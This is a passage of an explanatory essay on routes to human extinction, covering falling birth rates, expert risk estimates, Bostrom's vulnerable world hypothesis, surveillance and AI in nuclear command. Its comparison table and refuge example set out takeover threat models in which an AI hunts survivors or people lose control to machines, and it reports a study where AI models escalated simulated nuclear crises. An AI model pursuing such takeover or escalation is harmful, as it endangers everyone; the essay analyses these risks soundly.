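A civilization could also end peacefully. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) proposes that intelligent species stop having enough children. Women worldwide averaged 5.3 children in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep the population stable. Dougan expects the average to settle at about 1.35. The population would then peak at 10.3 billion in 2084 and fall below 10,000 around the year 3000. At 0.6 children per woman, it would reach that level by 2434.

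Dougan argues that the same thing could happen to any intelligent species. Evolution would favour small families in an animal with no predators. Medicine would then keep more of the young alive, contraception would make births a choice, and a comfortable life would offer attractive alternatives to raising children. He says no advanced economy has ever reversed such a decline.

Sixty years of falling birth rates are a weak basis for a forecast of nearly a thousand years. Hanson's argument about evolution also counts against the forecast, because the groups that have the most children come to make up most of the population. If a community of 1 million people kept its customs and grew by 1% a year, it would reach 1 billion in about 700 years. A shrinking society might also lose the factories that make contraceptives long before it fell to 10,000 people. For falling birth rates to be a Great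 Filter, every growing community would have to adopt the majority's low birth rates, on nearly every inhabited planet.

Dougan also has to explain why machines do not carry on alone. He argues that they will never become conscious and will stop once nobody needs them, and he takes the empty sky as evidence for this. But a machine would not have to be conscious to mine an asteroid and copy itself. And unless other civilizations existed to build such machines, the empty sky cannot show that machines always stop.

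### Civilizations that fall silent and return

L usually stands for one unbroken period, but a civilization may collapse and recover several times. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* therefore replaces L with a civilization's total lifespan multiplied by the share of that time it is active. In the least active of its simulated futures, that share was 38%, so 1,000 years would include about 380 detectable years. If their collapses were independent, two such civilizations would both be active about 14% of the time.

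Intermittent activity makes contact between two civilizations less likely, but it explains only a small part of the silence. If 1,000 such civilizations existed, about 380 would still be active at any moment. Some traces would also outlast a collapse, and by the team's formula, a trace that lasted 200 years longer would raise the chance of detection from 38% to 58%. Intermittent activity also doesn't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy, since a civilization could send out probes during a single active period.

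### What one civilization can learn about itself

Even a reliable figure for L would be only a starting point for judging humanity's chances. We can inspect our own arsenals, laboratories and AI systems, and what we find there should count for more than an average over species we know nothing about. We also cannot infer from the silence which ending to fear. From a distance, a planet would probably look much the same a few thousand years after a nuclear war, resource exhaustion or a long fall in births.

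*The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (2016) adds that future crises may not be independent, since many could have the same cause, such as scarcity. A species that solved that problem might avoid several crises at once. An average across species would not show this difference between them.

Hanson considers the discovery of life elsewhere bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps toward civilization are easy and that more of the filter that explains the silence lies ahead of us. The news would be worse if that life were closer to our own stage. Verendel and Häggström confirmed this result when they treated the difficulty of each step as independent. When they instead assumed that a universe friendly to simple life is equally friendly to advanced civilizations, finding life improved humanity's prospects. They call any such conclusion highly tentative.

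Microbes on Mars would be the nearest test, but only if they had arisen separately from life on Earth. Rocks thrown up by asteroid impacts can travel between the two planets and could have carried life from one to the other.

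## How likely experts judge each pathway to be

Published probabilities for most of the pathways rest on judgement, because there are no past human extinctions to count. Some natural hazards are easier to measure. Astronomers have traced the orbits of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of a 1 in 120,000 chance that one of that size will hit Earth in the coming century. Nobody can make a comparable measurement for nuclear war or AI.

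### The main estimates

The best-known figures come from Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so Ord's figures should be higher than estimates of extinction alone. Readers often mistake them for extinction estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament*, for example, gives his total as a 16% chance of extinction. In a 2024 talk, Ord said, without giving new numbers, that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book, the risk from nuclear war had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

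In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 specialists in the various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute asked them about extinction itself, defined as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. A later study by the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023.

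The table gives median answers for the groups and converts Ord's odds to percentages. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Who and when | Outcome | Horizon | AI | Engineered disease | Nuclear war | Climate change | Any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | – | 1% |
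| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | – | 6% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | – | – | – | – |
| Follow-up study, people concerned about AI | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 20% | – | – | – | – |
| Follow-up study, sceptics | Existential catastrophe | 2100 | 0.12% | – | – | – | – |

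AI has the highest estimate in every row that compares causes, but the experts agree little about the rest. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered disease to cause extinction, while Ord considered engineered disease more than thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war.

The specialists' figure for nuclear war is the hardest to accept. It is about a 1 in 180 chance that a nuclear war will leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, yet about a billion people still have food in the worst of the Rutgers simulations. The figure is also more than five times Ord's, although his covers a wider range of outcomes.

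The two groups in the tournament differed less about smaller disasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the superforecasters put it at 9%, with a catastrophe defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Dividing each group's extinction estimate by its catastrophe estimate suggests that the specialists expected about 30% of such catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 11% for the superforecasters. These percentages are rough, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. But much of the disagreement seems to be about whether a catastrophe would kill the last survivors, and even 11% looks high for a war or an ordinary epidemic.

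### Why the two groups did not converge

The organisers hoped that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to shared estimates. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, which debated in writing and summarised the best arguments for higher and lower estimates. The institute could not reward correct predictions of extinction after the event, so it mostly rewarded persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events and correct guesses about what other participants would say. After four months, few participants had changed their minds.

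The format was partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the debate covered too many questions. He noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, and found that many superforecasters suspected recent progress in AI was hype. In the discussion of the institute's announcement, another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username.

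More time might not have helped, though. In the follow-up study, participants spent between 50 and 100 hours on AI alone. The concerned group's estimate fell from about 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' barely moved from 0.1%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together, but they expected the best one they found to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

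The two sides agreed on more than you would expect from their numbers. Both saw about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in nearly all economically important fields. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics mostly expected the danger to come later. They may also have disagreed with the concerned group about how well societies cope with threats in general. In the tournament, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give them for disease and nuclear war, which technical disagreements about AI would not explain.

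*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) offers a psychological explanation for the continued disagreement. Participants who weighed each other's evidence carefully should have moved closer together, but those who mainly looked for support for their existing beliefs might not have, especially when a forecast was so distant that they would never be embarrassed by the result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. That pattern fits this explanation, but it would also fit a real danger that is still some way off. The same participants also overestimated how worried the others were, which looks more like bias.

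### What the short-term questions showed

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of the educated public. However, individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical member's.

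Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%.

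Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the specialists $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the specialists by more. The specialists seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

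These results are not necessarily a reason to trust the specialists about extinction by AI, because the institute found no significant link between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. A person can also be wrong about how fast AI will improve but right that it won't kill everyone. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI was only 1% even if AGI arrived by 2070. Faster progress should therefore raise their estimate, but perhaps not to the specialists' 3%.

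More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

### The Lancet Commission

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, an expert group set up by the medical journal, included the tournament's figures in its October 2026 report. The Commission looked for the largest future losses of health that policy could prevent. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that it measured each threat by the healthy years of life people would lose between 2025 and 2100. It took the difference between a plausible worst case and a plausible best case.

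The Commission named 17 threats, each forecast to cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life, about twice the toll of COVID-19. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) attributes 23 billion preventable lost years to obesity alone. The Commission placed only nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI in a separate class of threats that could cause extinction by 2100.

The Commission relied on expert opinion and the tournament to judge the risk of extinction. Its figures for AI, 0.4% and 3%, come from the tournament. Natalia Kanem, a co-chair, called the risk from each of the two threats "non-zero". The Commission accepts that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but left them out because it considered them too unlikely before 2100.

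Extinction needs its own class, as a rough calculation shows. If 8 billion people each lost 40 healthy years, the total loss would be 320 billion years. A 0.4% chance of that gives an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, and a 3% chance gives 9.6 billion, so extinction by AI would rank below obesity on either figure. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would never be born, and Derek Parfit thought the loss of those future lives was most of what made extinction so bad.

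Climate change ranks one class lower. Limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save 1.89 billion healthy years of life, according to *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026). In *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, Cribb (2026) interprets the report to mean that climate breakdown is an extinction risk only in later centuries. If so, a cut-off at 2100 would explain the lower ranking. The physical evidence also supports that ranking, since 4.4°C is far less warming than it would take to make every region too hot for people.

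"Malicious use" is a misleading name for the AI threat, because the threat includes AI that nobody is misusing. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the report's list of dangers, which starts with deliberate misuse, such as designing biological weapons. The list ends with "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", which might try to disempower or eliminate people. The tournament's figures also cover extinction by AI in general, so 0.4% and 3% are not estimates of the chance that a person will use AI to kill everyone.

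### If the risk repeats every century

A risk that seems tolerable for one century can become overwhelming if it never goes away. If the chance of catastrophe is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r)^n.

If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to every century, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half within four centuries and to about 16% after ten. The tournament's estimates cover only 78 years. If those rates continued for a thousand years, the chance of survival would be about 88% using the superforecasters' estimate and 45% using the specialists'.

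But there is little reason to expect the risk to stay the same every century. AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total, and humanity may go through the transition to very capable AI only once. If the risk started at 1 in 6 and halved every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 70%, and it would hardly fall after that. New weapons could instead raise the risk. Ord gives humanity about an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which would be impossible if the risk stayed at 1 in 6.

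It is a mistake to multiply out someone's best guess for this century's risk over a thousand years, because that ignores uncertainty about the rate. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be zero or 1 in 3. The risk for the next century is then 1 in 6. If it were known to be 1 in 6 every century, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16%. With the uncertain rate, it is 51%, because there is a 50% chance that there is no danger at all.

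### What is wrong with the numbers

Events will hardly ever show which forecasters were right. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to check, and survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimates. An observer who finds the specialists' 3% for AI and the superforecasters' 0.4% equally credible should raise her confidence in the superforecasters from 50% to only 50.7% if humanity survives to 2100.

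Survivorship bias can make humanity's long record look too reassuring, but it matters less for disasters that leave many survivors, such as nuclear war. The problem with the nuclear record is that it is short. The Lancet Commission counts 21 nuclear close calls between 1948 and 2010, none of which led to nuclear war. Even if each had carried a 13% chance of war, there would have been about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding war in all 21.

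Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. In the tournament, 42% of the specialists had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the specialists dropped out, as did 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement suspects that the specialists who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments that the world might end.

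People who attend conferences on global catastrophes are presumably not typical either. A report from a 2008 conference at Oxford put the chance of extinction by 2100 at one in five, according to *Covid-19 Has Shown Humanity's Vulnerability. It's Time to Take Existential Risks Seriously* (Bastani, 2021). This kind of selection is hard to correct for, because people who study a danger may be worried for good reasons. Even groups with a good forecasting record disagree. In mid-2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance to one catastrophe, while the tournament's superforecasters gave 9% to a very similar one.

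Public figures often estimate the chance of an AI disaster without defining the disaster clearly. Anderson reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic sees a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" with AI, and that Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, specified the outcome more precisely, giving a chance of more than 10% that AI will kill all humans within a decade. Amodei's outcome could include disasters that almost everyone survives, so his higher number doesn't mean he is more pessimistic than Hubinger.

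Wording can change answers even when the outcome is clearly defined. Grace and her colleagues asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, although a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it.

A survey of the public alongside the tournament found a far larger effect. People who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version may have come with examples of very rare events, which would explain part of the difference. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the specialists had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities.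 That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change estimates by a factor of 1,000.

### Why people make estimates anyway

When a government decides how much to spend on refuges or AI safety, it makes an assumption about the size of the risk, even if it never gives a number. A government that spends nothing, for example, is acting as if the risk were too small to matter. An explicit estimate at least lets others challenge that assumption. Karger and colleagues defend their methods as a way to inform such debates, but accept that even skilled forecasters are limited in what they can say about unprecedented events.

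Some decisions do not require a precise estimate of the risk. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by AI by a tenth. With 8 billion people alive, it would save an average of 3.2 million lives if the superforecasters are right and 24 million if the specialists are, so a government might well pay for it in either case. If the true risk were a million times lower than the superforecasters think, the measure would save an average of about three lives.

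## What the pathways share and how one leads to another

A war can cause a famine, and a shortage can help to cause a war. Most published estimates give each cause of extinction its own probability, which makes the pathways look easier to separate than they are.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Speed | Warning | Must anyone intend harm? | How it could reach the last survivors | Precedent | Recovery |
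|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Days, then years of cold | Minutes | No, a false alarm is enough | Crops fail for too long | Two cities bombed in 1945 | Likely |
| Engineered disease | Months, or years if it spreads unnoticed | Weeks, or none | No, an accident is enough | People carry it | Natural pandemics | Likely |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown | Unknown | No | They live in soil, water and animals | None | Doubtful |
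| Resource depletion | Decades to centuries | Decades | No | It hardly could, because demand falls as people die | Regional declines | Likely, but with less coal and oil |
| Failed recovery | Centuries or longer | Centuries | No | A natural disaster strikes people without industry | No permanent case | None |
| Overheated planet | Decades to centuries | Decades | No | Heat reaches every region | None for humans | Very slow |
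| War with AI | Unknown | Perhaps none | Yes, on at least one side | The winner hunts them | None | Possible if humans keep control |
| Extermination by AI | Unknown | Perhaps none | No, people could die as a side effect | The AI hunts them or ruins the planet | None | None |
| Gradual loss of control to AI | Decades | Decades, but easy to miss | No | Whoever runs the machines stops supporting people | Partly, in oil states | Hard once people lose influence |

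The most important difference between the pathways is that only an agent can pursue survivors. Suppose people hide in 100 refuges, and a disaster has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all of them is about 0.6%. Now suppose an AI searches for the refuges instead, and each year has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one that remains, again independently. After 20 years, the chance that even one is left is about 0.01%. An attacker that keeps searching can therefore be more dangerous to the species than a single disaster that is much more likely to destroy any given refuge.

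It also matters whether the harm continues as people die. Overfishing and most epidemics slow down when fewer people are left. But carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, mirror bacteria would not need human hosts, and self-sustaining machines could keep heating the planet after their owners were dead. These are the main harms that could reach every refuge without being aimed at it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

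*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball.

"By default" refers to the world as it is now, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Police cannot reliably stop every individual from preparing an attack, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. His argument is therefore mainly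 about collapse. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He describes four types of vulnerability. The last column gives the closest case among the pathways.

| Type | Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want destruction and can cause it | Engineered disease, if it becomes easy to make |
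| 2a | Whoever launches nuclear missiles first wins | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do harm | Nuclear war, or a race to build AI |
| 2b | Global warming is several times worse than it is | Many people each do a little harm | Climate change and overfishing |
| 0 | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Everyone thinks the technology is safe | Mirror bacteria, if nobody had noticed the danger |

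Several of these pathways arise partly because whoever takes a risk gets the benefit while everyone bears the danger. If a country with 4% of the world's population runs a project with a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected death toll is 80 million, but only 3.2 million of those are its own people. Individuals face the same temptation, and Bostrom guesses that half of humanity would take part in a harmful practice if doing so saved each of them even 1% of their income.

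Rivalry makes it harder to stop developing a dangerous technology. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. Such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a test bomb to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the 1942 calculations had shown a 1% chance of ignition, and resolving the question had required ten more years of study. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI: developers who are racing cannot stop long enough to notice and solve the difficult safety problems, so they solve only the easiest.

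Technology can also spread faster than anyone can control it. Nuclear weapons have stayed with nine states largely because the material for them is hard to make. If one person in a million wanted mass destruction, that would be 8,000 people worldwide. Persuading half of them to change their minds would prevent devastation only if the weapon needed more than 4,000 attackers but no more than 8,000, and some weapons might need just one. Bostrom estimates that halving their number would reduce this type of risk by only 5% or 10%.

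### Surveillance as a remedy and a danger

Bostrom concludes that civilization could protect itself from most black balls by combining strong global governance with policing that could stop almost any attack before it happened. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. It might have to be in place before the dangerous invention appeared, since there could be as little as a few hours' warning.

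He acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government survive, and he does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that a totalitarian regime with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might become permanent. A permanent regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

Surveillance might also create the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, describes a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so seems to justify more surveillance. His main example is a character in a science-fiction novel. Oppression is also not the only cause of radicalisation, since Aum Shinrikyo recruited its members in democratic Japan. He proposes deradicalising people and mapping possible technologies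 in advance to find the dangerous ones. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what protecting "humanity" required, and fear that a global security elite would serve its own interests.

In a discussion of the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author argues that cheap vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without surveillance. A defender of Bostrom replies that such a disease would not be a black ball. The reply is correct, but it makes Bostrom's claim much narrower. The claim now covers only threats that defeat every defence except surveillance, and nobody can tell in advance whether a new threat will do so.

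### From shortage to nuclear war

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) describes climate change, ecological collapse and weapons of mass destruction as making one another worse. A path from warming to nuclear war would have several steps, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

There is good evidence that warming and overuse would reduce harvests and water supplies. To lead to nuclear war, these shortages would then have to worsen a dispute between nuclear-armed states. India and Pakistan depend on the same rivers, which they share under a 1960 treaty. In April 2025 India suspended the treaty after gunmen killed tourists in Kashmir, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Water clearly made the crisis more dangerous, but the killings started it, and the treaty had stayed in force through earlier wars.

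The dispute would then have to become a war. Bostrom notes that some scholars credit the long decline in wars of conquest partly to economics, because seizing land is no longer very profitable in an industrial economy. Scarce farmland could make conquest profitable again. However, most research on climate and conflict concerns violence within countries, so it provides little evidence about wars between states. Finally, someone would have to use nuclear weapons, which neither side did in 2025.

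Even a weak link between two pathways could matter. If the chance of nuclear war were 0.5% a year and resource shortages raised it to 0.6%, both invented figures, the risk over 50 years would rise from about 22% to 26%.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

In 1983 the Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. AI could make such a mistake more dangerous by leaving people less time to catch it.

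Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could combine satellite and radar data to find China's missiles and destroy them before China could respond. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* summarises a New York Times review of more than a hundred Chinese studies, in which researchers warn that the time for a decision could fall from 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. China might then feel forced to launch as soon as it detected an attack, before confirming it. The 90 seconds is a fear rather than a measurement, but the fear alone could change how China prepares its missiles long before any alarm.

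Officers might also trust the machine too much. *AI και πυρηνικός όλεθρος* (in.gr, 2026) reports SIPRI's concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer over one's own judgement. An enemy could deceive the system by making small changes to its data.

Better AI could reduce false alarms, but leaders would still need time to check them. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000 on any day and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000. If the system never misses an attack, only about 1% of its alarms are real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, about 9% of all alarms would be real, so a leader who launched on every alarm would still usually start a war by mistake.

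AI advisers might not encourage patience either. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* describes a King's College London study in which three AI models played out nuclear crises. Nuclear signalling occurred in 95% of the games, and none of the models chose to give way. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained without a deadline but escalated sharply with one, which is worrying if real decision times are shrinking. But no government is known to have made a language model an adviser in nuclear crises.

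China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only the final decision, so a president could make that decision personally and still rely on an AI's mistaken report. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that putting AI into nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* finds that using AI does not in itself make nuclear use more likely, though it leaves more room for error.

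### A second shock after a collapse

A nuclear war would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats, as ÓhÉigeartaigh points out. Survivors would have fewer laboratories to identify a new disease, fewer factories to make vaccines, and little spare food if another harvest failed.

Humanity would still probably survive a second disaster. If a war left a billion people and an epidemic then killed 99% of them, 10 million would remain. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, even though many of those species were far less numerous than humans. A second shock is therefore most dangerous when the first leaves only a few thousand people, or when all the survivors live in the same place.

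A long recovery would give natural disasters more time to strike. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, put the chance of a volcanic supereruption at about 1 in 15,000 a year. Jehn thinks rebuilding from hunting and gathering might take 5,000 years, and the chance of at least one supereruption in that time is about 28%. But people with stone tools survived the Toba supereruption 74,000 years ago, and volcanologists doubt that one eruption could end the species.

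A collapse would also remove some dangers. Without chip factories, nobody could build a superintelligence, and without air travel, a new disease would spread more slowly.

### When risks are not independent

Suppose two disasters each have a 10% chance of happening this century. The chance that at least one happens and the chance that both happen depend on how the disasters are connected.

| Connection | At least one happens | Both happen |
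|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 1% |
| Both usually have the same cause | 12% | 8% |
| Either one prevents the other | 20% | 0% |

If hostility between great powers tends to cause both disasters, treating them as independent overestimates the chance of at least one and greatly underestimates the chance of both. If extinction requires both, the true risk is eight times the estimate. But if the first disaster would prevent the second, as a nuclear war might by stopping AI development, the same calculation gives some chance of both happening when the true chance is zero.

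### Remedies that help and remedies that harm

Stored food would help after a nuclear war, a large eruption or an asteroid strike, and during an epidemic that kept farm workers at home. It would do little against a permanent loss of farmland or an AI that hunted survivors. Disease surveillance would help against natural epidemics and those engineered by a person or an AI. Giving leaders more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would protect against faulty sensors, hackers and an AI that faked an attack. It would also protect against deepfakes, which Erin Dumbacher fears could convince a leader that an attack was coming (Dnes.bg, *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?*).

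Other remedies can reduce one danger while creating another. Willis and colleagues list missile defences and strikes on enemy weapons as ways to limit the damage from a nuclear war. But a country that could destroy most of its rival's missiles and intercept the rest might be tempted to attack first, and its rival, fearing this, might attack even sooner. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, warns more generally that treating such threats as matters of national security could make them worse.

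Stopping all new technology would prevent new weapons, but Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. That is difficult when the same technology is both dangerous and protective. Robots that kept farms and power stations running during a deadly pandemic could save billions of people, but they would also remove one of a hostile AI's main reasons to keep people alive.
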